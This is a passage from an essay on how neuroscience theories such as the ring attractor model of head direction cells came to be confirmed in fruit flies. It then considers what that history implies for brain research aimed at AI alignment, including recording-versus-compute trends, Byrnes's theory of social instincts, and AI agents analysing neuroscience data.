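Head direction cells fire when an animal's head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is. James Ranck reported them in rats in 1984. They keep their preferred directions for some time in the dark, so they can't depend only on what the rat sees at that moment. *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* (Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, 1995) proposed a circuit that could maintain these preferred directions in the dark.

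The head direction cells can be pictured in a circle, ordered by preferred direction. Neighbours excite each other and distant cells inhibit each other, so the only stable state is a single cluster of active cells, which works like a compass needle. Two sets of "rotation cells" move the cluster. Each rotation cell becomes active only when it receives both input from the head direction cell at its own position and a signal from the inner ear that the head is turning a particular way. It then excites the next head direction cell on that side, which shifts the cluster. A faster turn produces a stronger signal and a faster shift.

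Skaggs and colleagues started with more biology than Jeffress did. They already knew the cells and their properties, and lacked only the connections. They listed experiments that could test the model. Hot or cold water in a rat's ears stimulates the balance organs, so in the dark it should make head direction cells fire in regular bursts, as if the animal were spinning. A landmark at the edge of an arena should control the cells better than the same landmark halfway to the centre, because its direction changes less as the rat walks around.

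Researchers found the matching circuit in the fruit fly. Janelia's *Brain Compass Keeps Flies on Course, Even in the Dark* (2015) describes how Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman put tethered flies on a small ball in front of a screen that turned as the flies did. Seelig and Jayaraman wanted to know whether flies have anything like head direction cells, so they imaged the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure where they suspected such cells might be. They saw a single patch of activity that moved around the doughnut as the fly turned.

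A moving patch alone is weak evidence for the model's connections, because something else could produce the same pattern. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) therefore tested the connections by using light to create a second, artificial patch. The original disappeared, as it should if active cells inhibit the rest. According to Singer, in *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation*, replacing a patch took the same laser power whether the new one was 90 or 180 degrees away. This suggested that each cell inhibits all the others about equally, rather than inhibiting those on the opposite side most, as in another version of the model.

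In the same year, Turner-Evans et al. (2017) investigated how the patch moves, and noted that experimental support for mechanisms like the one proposed in 1995 had been limited. The fly turned out to have neurons that respond to both heading and turning, with connections that shift the patch to one side. Vafidis, Owald and colleagues point out in *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models* (2022) that the 1995 model and several later ones had predicted such cells. In Nautilus' *The Brain Cells That Guide Animals* (2020), the neurobiologist Yvette Fisher says that further work on flies supports the model's requirement that experience can change the connections from visual neurons.

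Jayaraman told Singer that the fly's network is "almost exactly" what Skaggs and colleagues had proposed in 1995. But people give the network's doughnut shape too much weight. Skaggs and colleagues drew their cells in circles only to make the model easier to explain, and wrote that the layout did not reflect the brain's anatomy. A scattered set of cells with the right connections would have confirmed the theory just as well, though it would have been far harder to find.

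The fly's compass is small but accurate, which also contradicted a common assumption among theorists that such rings need many neurons to keep the needle from drifting. Janelia's *Small brains can accomplish big things, according to new theoretical research* (2024) recounts that Marcella Noorman first tried to prove that a small ring could not work without extra features. She failed, and then showed that as few as four neurons are enough if their connections have precisely the right strengths.

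The theory remains less certain in mammals, the animals it was meant for. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) write in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* that nobody has yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between mammalian head direction cells.

### When the tools arrived

| Theory | Animal it was meant for or based on | Animal with the matching circuit | Years from theory to match | What removed the obstacle |
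|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffress's model, 1948 | People | Barn owl, 1988 | 40 | A timing pathway to trace, and stains for single axons |
| Motion detector, 1956 | Beetle | Fruit fly, 2013 (cells) and 2022 (multiplication) | 57 and 66 | Genetic access to small neurons, activity imaging, wiring maps |
| Ring model, 1995 | Rat | Fruit fly, 2015 (moving activity) and 2017 (tests of the network) | 20 and 22 | Genetic access, activity imaging, control of neurons with light |

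The two fly circuits are the most informative comparison. Theorists proposed them 39 years apart, but experimenters found the matching neurons within two years of each other, once the same tools worked on both circuits. Proposing one theory decades earlier did almost nothing to bring forward the discovery of its neurons. This fits the idea that the tools determined when the neurons were found, and that the theories mainly affected what researchers did once they had the tools.

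In all three cases, the match also came from a different species than the one the theory was meant for. Researchers who can look in many animals have a good chance of finding one whose circuit is neat enough to recognize. This is a sensible way to make a discovery, and the theory may be what lets them recognize the circuit, but searching this way makes the theory look more general than it is. Jeffress had people in mind, and the owl's delay lines turned out to be a poor guide to mammals. The ring model could also turn out to be a poor guide to rats, although the evidence from rodents has so far been more favourable to it.

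### Random walks and useful failures

Samuel Gershman, who studies learning and decision-making at Harvard, thinks neuroscience suffers from too little theory. In The Transmitter's *Breaking the barrier between theorists and experimentalists*, Gershman writes that when researchers collect data first and look for a hypothesis afterwards, each chooses the next experiment based on their last one. They all go in different directions, and the field as a whole doesn't advance in any particular one. Gershman calls this "random walk science".

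In the mathematical version of this image, a walker who takes 100 steps of equal length in random directions typically ends up about 10 steps from the start, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. A walker who keeps to one direction ends up 100 steps away. This helps only if the direction is right, since a wrong one takes the walker 100 steps away from the goal. Critics of Jeffress's influence on mammalian research think it led the field in the wrong direction in roughly this way.

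Gershman's examples of success are research on dopamine and learning, and on how part of the cortex contributes to decisions. Gershman writes that these experiments "would never have been conceived in the absence of theory". This is clearly true of one of them, because Gershman and colleagues built paths through a virtual-reality track to distinguish two theories of dopamine. That is a good argument for having two theories and testing them against each other, but it is weaker support for the claim that a field with a theory finds its circuits sooner, because an experiment designed to distinguish two theories could not exist without them.

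The owl work also fits neither side of Gershman's division well. Payne's and Konishi's hypotheses about behaviour guided the research long before a theory of the circuit did. Gershman warns that "if we don't know what we're looking for, we'll never find it", yet Knudsen and Konishi apparently found the map of space without looking for Jeffress's circuit. The warning applies much better to the later stage of the work, when the evidence was a drift of 160 µs that somebody had to think of measuring.

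Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, instead treat a theory as a tool and judge it by which problems it solves, how easily and how well. On this view, Jeffress's model solves the problem of how an owl detects microsecond delays but not the problem of why a gerbil's cells prefer delays outside the gerbil's range, and it makes little sense to ask whether the model is simply true or false.

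They also argue that models are often most valuable when they fall short, citing work on the sense of direction. Early ring models needed connections among head direction cells that anatomists could not find in the relevant brain region. That failure led researchers back to the recordings, where they found that the cells' responses were more complicated than anyone had described, in a way that matched a version of the model without those connections.

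This is close to Leibold and Grothe's defence of Jeffress and has the same weakness. If a theory is considered useful whether its predictions succeed or fail, hardly any result can count against its usefulness. Asking whether the theory saved time at least allows for an unfavourable answer, because a theory can produce a dozen good hypotheses and still delay the right one by twenty years.

The group's recommendation that theorists state a theory's domain, meaning the set of phenomena it is supposed to explain, would have helped in this case. Jeffress's domain was human hearing, and later researchers extended his theory to cats, guinea pigs and gerbils without much discussion of whether a small head or a low frequency should make a difference. Harper and McAlpine's calculation of when evenly spread best ITDs are worth having would have been a natural way to set the theory's limits, but it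 did not appear until 2004.

### Three successes and no control group

Three theories are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a fair sample. People remember the Jeffress, Hassenstein-Reichardt and ring models because somebody eventually found circuits that resembled them. Theories whose circuits never turned up are much easier to forget. Three matches would be an impressive record if theorists had proposed six circuits as explicit as these, but much less so if they had proposed sixty, and the other 57 might have wasted a good deal of experimental effort.

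There is also no control group. To estimate how much time a theory saves, researchers would need to compare pairs of similar circuits, one with an explicit theory in advance and one without, and time the searches in each pair from when the necessary tools became available. They would have to choose theories as they were published and follow each one forward, including the failures, because starting with solved circuits and looking back for a theory would bias the sample toward successes.

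Even a careful comparison would probably slightly overstate how much having a theory first speeds discovery. Theorists tend to choose problems with clean mathematical solutions, such as measuring a delay or keeping track of an angle. The brain circuits that solve these problems may also be more orderly, and so easier for experimenters to recognize even without a theory.

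## What the case implies for neuroscience aimed at AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act on the values that people intend them to have. Some researchers think studying the brain could help, because something in it must let most people pursue their own goals while cooperating with others. They also hope alignment will help neuroscience. If neuroscientists had to answer a few specific questions for AI developers, they might form the precise hypotheses their field often lacks, and find answers soon enough to affect how companies build AI.

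In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) evaluated eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer, from copying how the brain recognizes objects to simulating whole brains. They do not want to copy every human trait, since people wage war and are easy to manipulate. They concede that neuroscience has moved too slowly to keep up with AI, and they call for stronger theory about when and why brain-inspired methods improve safety.

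In The Transmitter article *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, a member of the team lists some of the questions: why tiny changes to an image fool AI systems but not people, how the brain balances competing rewards, and how we simulate other minds well enough to cooperate. The article calls these aspects of cognition "poorly characterized".

These are good questions, but none is yet a hypothesis like Jeffress's. Alignment researchers can say which answers would be valuable, but someone still has to propose a mechanism.

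### Neurons recorded and computers built

Mineault and colleagues measured progress in recording by the number of neurons recorded at once. They used a language model to screen 44,000 abstracts and extract figures from the promising papers, checked the results by hand, and added earlier databases. They fitted a trend to the largest recordings made after 1990 and found that the number of neurons doubled every 5.2 years for electrophysiology, which uses electrodes, and every 1.6 years for imaging of the kind used in the fruit fly studies.

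Other estimates vary. According to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording used 56 studies in 2011 to estimate a doubling time of 7.4 years for electrodes. The guess in a 2021 blog post, *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech*, was 3.5 years for electrodes and two for imaging. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, also took the speed of each measurement into account and found roughly a hundredfold improvement since 2008, which works out at a doubling every 2.6 years.

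The 2024 roadmap gave a doubling time of 6 to 10 months for AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives 5.2 months for the computation used to train leading language models and 9 months for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes (2011 estimate) | 7.4 years | 1.6-fold |
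| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes (Mineault and colleagues) | 5.2 years | 1.9-fold |
| Neurons imaged at once (Mineault and colleagues) | 1.6 years | 9-fold |
| Neurons multiplied by measurement speed (from Zanichelli and colleagues) | 2.6 years | 4-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter (Epoch AI) | 9 months | 100-fold |
| Computation used to train leading language models (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | 3,000-fold |

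Mineault and colleagues think that enough money and coordination could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years. That would still mean only a sixfold increase in five years.

The gap matters most for research that relies on large amounts of data. The roadmap proposes, among other things, training networks called digital twins to predict how neurons respond to any image. Steady gains in their accuracy require exponentially more data. Finding the owl's delay lines took far less data, because Carr and Konishi knew what to measure and recorded from one axon at a time. Mineault and colleagues do not expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain soon enough to help with AI safety, so researchers will have to choose which neurons to record. A good theory can guide that choice, which is probably the best argument for starting from sharp questions.

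### What made the owl's question answerable

Konishi's group could control the sound, measure the owl's response precisely and reach the circuit. They also had a falsifiable theory and a species suited to the question.

The table compares the owl work with two questions that matter for alignment: how the brain generates social motives, and what objectives it learns from.

| Feature | Sound localization in the owl | Social motives | Learning objectives |
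|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable input | ITD | Hours of isolation or tickling, but hard to define for respect or shame | Food or a tutor's song, but hard to define for most human goals |
| Precise behaviour | Head turns | Laughter or time spent with others, but no agreed measure of kindness | Songs measured in milliseconds, but human choices have many causes |
| Explicit algorithm that could fail | Jeffress's model | A partial sketch | Good for how rewards drive learning, poor for what the rewards are |
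| Reachable circuit | Brainstem, near the ear | Deep in the brain, but researchers have identified some of the cells in mice | Dopamine neurons, with inputs from much of the brain |
| Well-chosen species | Barn owl | Mice and rats, perhaps too unlike people | Songbirds and fruit flies for narrow versions |

The checklist is based on one success, so some of its features may matter less than they seem. Both alignment questions fit the checklist well when researchers narrow them to one behaviour in one animal, but poorly when the questions are about human values in general.

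### How the brain generates social motives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed an answer to the first question. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two parts. A "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world from experience. A "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that produce reactions and rewards.

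This division creates a puzzle. A person who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist may feel ashamed, but evolution cannot have built a circuit that recognizes scientists. Somehow an innate reaction has to become attached to a concept that the brain learned later. Byrnes thinks circuits he calls Thought Assessors make the connection:

1. An innate circuit produces a reaction, such as laughing or flinching.
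2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict that reaction.
3. Connections that improve the prediction survive, and the others weaken.
4. Eventually a learned idea can activate the Thought Assessor, and through it the innate circuit.

Suppose a Thought Assessor corrects half of its error in each episode, and the reaction has a strength of 1. Over three episodes, its prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. An idea can now trigger the innate circuit without the circuit having to represent that idea.

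Some evidence fits this account. The mouse hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types, as we would expect if many specialized circuits evolved there. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company. But many other theories of social instinct would also predict specialized circuits in these areas.

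Finding cells that learn to predict an innate reaction would not be strong evidence for Byrnes's theory either, because ordinary conditioning requires something similar. His more distinctive claim is that the brain has hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, each trained by its own signal. An experimenter could test this by pairing one sound with a fear reaction and another with a drive to seek company, then silencing the neurons thought to carry one of the training signals. If the signals are separate, the animal should stop learning about one sound but not the other. If both kinds of learning depend on one general reward signal, both should suffer. Fruit flies offer some support for separate signals, since they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that serve different compartments of a learning centre.

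Laughter might be an even better place to start. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe. According to Asterisk, researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. An experimenter could vary danger and safety separately, much as Moiseff and Konishi used earphones to separate timing from loudness. If rats laughed just as much without the mild danger, or without the safety, that would count against the theory.

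Explaining laughter in rats would still be a long way from explaining human kindness. Byrnes's paper *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) aims to explain the drives behind compassion, spite and the sense of justice, among others. In the forum version, he offers a hypothesis for what the solution "might generally look like". An earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, was meant only to "gesture at the kinds of algorithms" that researchers should look for. Jeffress's drawing was much more specific, and separate experiments could disprove each of its main parts.

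The Asterisk article is sympathetic to Byrnes but says that testing the theory without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". It estimates that the work would need large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years. If it took five years and the trend in the table continued, developers would by then be training models with 3,000 times today's computation.

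### What the brain learns from

AI developers train a network to reduce a number, called a loss, or to increase one, called a reward. If the brain learns in a similar way, researchers might discover its objectives and train AI systems on safer versions of them.

One approach is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which best predicts the activity of real neurons. A public ranking called Brain-Score does this for vision. Mineault and colleagues found that scores on nine sets of recordings had stayed flat for about six years, while AI systems improved rapidly on most other tests. They suggest that the networks are too similar to each other, and that the scores are noisy and do not distinguish well between objectives.

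Work on language has the same problem. A network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting brain activity in monolingual English speakers listening to podcasts. We therefore cannot infer from a good match which objective the brain uses, just as researchers could not infer from finding neurons sensitive to ITDs whether Jeffress or Békésy was right.

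Another approach is to work backwards from dopamine neurons, many of which signal whether events turned out better or worse than expected. In its simplest form, the theory says

dopamine signal = reward + value expected now − value expected a moment ago

If an animal unexpectedly receives food worth 1, the signal is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If it instead hears a tone that reliably predicts the food, the signal is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The dopamine burst is the same in both cases, although only the food is a reward. To recover the reward from the signal, researchers also need to know what the animal expected.

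Real rewards are harder to recover than this. Mineault and colleagues point out that such rewards arise inside the brain, combine many drives and change over a lifetime. They also depend on need, so water rewards a thirsty animal but not one that has just drunk.

Songbirds are the most encouraging case. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises until its version matches. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. Researchers can record the older bird's song, measure the young bird's errors to the millisecond, and record from the neurons that respond to those errors. According to Asterisk, the error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate, so they also depend on the social setting.

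The songbird meets nearly every condition on the owl checklist, and researchers have learned a lot from it about how an animal can reward itself for meeting a learned standard. They already knew roughly what that standard was because they could listen to the tutor's song, but nobody has a comparable record of the standards a child is learning to meet.

### From animals to people to machines

Results from the owl did not carry over well to the gerbil, even though both animals use the same physical cue to locate sounds. Research on social motives would need two more ambitious transfers, from animals to people and from people to machines. If each transfer had an independent 50% chance of working, only one finding in four would survive both. Nobody knows the real odds, and one failure between owls and gerbils is not enough to estimate them.

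The reasons for that failure are more informative. The owl's arrangement suits high frequencies and the size of its head, and its ancestors evolved their hearing separately from ours. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a 2026 report by Zador, Fellous and colleagues on a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation, uses the owl's head as an example of how a body shapes the problems its brain has to solve. Social instincts probably depend on the body as well. A circuit that helps a baby bond with its parents can rely on faces, warmth and years of dependence, and a language model has none of these.

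A general principle may still transfer where a circuit does not. Owls and mammals both detect coincidences, and Harper and McAlpine's theory offers a single explanation for why best ITDs are arranged differently in the two groups.

Principles have also passed from brains to machines. Zador and colleagues cite convolutional networks, which engineers based on the layered organization of the visual cortex. Their dopamine example is less convincing, because Wolfram Schultz's recordings supported a learning rule that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had already worked out independently.

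Finding a general principle may itself take a long time. Harper and McAlpine published theirs only after recordings from several species had given conflicting results. Asterisk suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, which would be a sensible way to avoid relying on one convenient animal.

A principle can also be too general to help. If Byrnes is right that innate signals train the brain to care about certain learned ideas, an AI developer would know how to build in a motive, but the same method could produce selfish motives as easily as kind ones. Byrnes wants researchers to identify the particular drives behind human kindness, edit them and install them in AI. That requires knowing the details, which transferred worst from owls to gerbils.

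It would also be harder to check whether the transfer had worked. Engineers could see immediately whether a convolutional network recognized more images, but a system with a social motive copied from the brain might pass every test and still behave badly in a situation nobody had tested. Asterisk adds that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

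Byrnes expects developers to move from language models to systems that learn continuously, more like a brain. If they don't need to, his theory will have little to offer them, as Asterisk acknowledges. Zador and colleagues report that nearly all of the industry's investment still goes into one design, the transformer, trained on fixed datasets.

### What AI can speed up

Rapid AI progress leaves neuroscientists less time, but it also gives them better tools. The clearest gain so far is in mapping connections between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete map of a worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. AI now does much of the tracing that people used to do by hand. Because the tissue is already dead, researchers can also take as long as they need to map it.

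AI can take over much of the data analysis as well. *NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that plans an analysis of brain recordings, writes the code and reports the results. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose coding agents on the analysis of fruit fly experiments, divided into seven stages, most of which take a scientist days to months to program.

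The agents reliably handled several stages, such as recognizing when a fly was walking, but none completed the whole analysis correctly. They did worst when they were given no measure of success and had to judge their own work. For example, every attempt to track several flies at once failed. That task also requires difficult visual reasoning, so the missing measure may only partly explain the failures. Horstmann and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed, so some of these limits may already be gone.

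Their result suggests that a theory like Jeffress's may be even more useful to AI agents than it was to Konishi's group. An agent told to check whether spikes arrive later with depth, in opposite directions for the two ears, has a clear test to run, unlike one told to find out how the owl hears.

AI can also help produce the theories. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses for a scientist to edit or reject, and can also choose its own. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) presents agents that automate the whole cycle of building and testing computer models of human thought. Running this cycle with real human participants remains an open challenge.

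Experiments on living animals are harder to speed up, because software can reduce the amount of data needed but not the time animals take to mature or adapt. Owls took weeks to get used to Payne's dark room or to adjust to Knudsen's prisms. Mineault and colleagues estimate that a good digital twin of one visual area in macaques would need 26 hours of recordings, while a single session with current probes lasts three or four.

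New instruments will help with some of this. The Allen Institute's *Neuropixels Opto sheds new light into deepest regions of the brain* (2026) announced a probe that can record from neurons and stimulate them with light at the same time, even in the deepest parts of the brain. The probe could be very useful for studying the hypothalamus, because recordings alone often cannot show which neurons cause a behaviour.

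Other instruments have gained speed rather than depth. Rockefeller University's *Novel tool gives researchers a better view of brain wiring* describes a microscope that images the voltage of nearly 200 neurons up to 2,000 times a second. It reaches only half a millimetre into tissue, so it cannot image the hypothalamus. Each frame also lasts at least 500 µs, about three times the longest delay that Carr and Konishi measured along the owl's axons.

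Work on animals and instruments could limit how much AI speeds up a project. Suppose a project takes seven years, as the last stage of the owl work did, and that this work takes 60 per cent of the time (an invented figure). If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project takes 4.2 + 2.8 / 10, or about 4.5 years. Even if everything else took no time, it would still take 4.2 years.

AI could save more time than this if it helped researchers avoid unnecessary experiments. Harper and McAlpine's calculation required no animals, and if someone had done it in the 1970s, physiologists would have had a good reason to sort their recordings by frequency from the start. An AI system could now do many such calculations before anyone records from an animal. Alignment researchers could take the same approach to social motives by asking which theories predict different results in a mouse and which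 of those differences should also appear in people.
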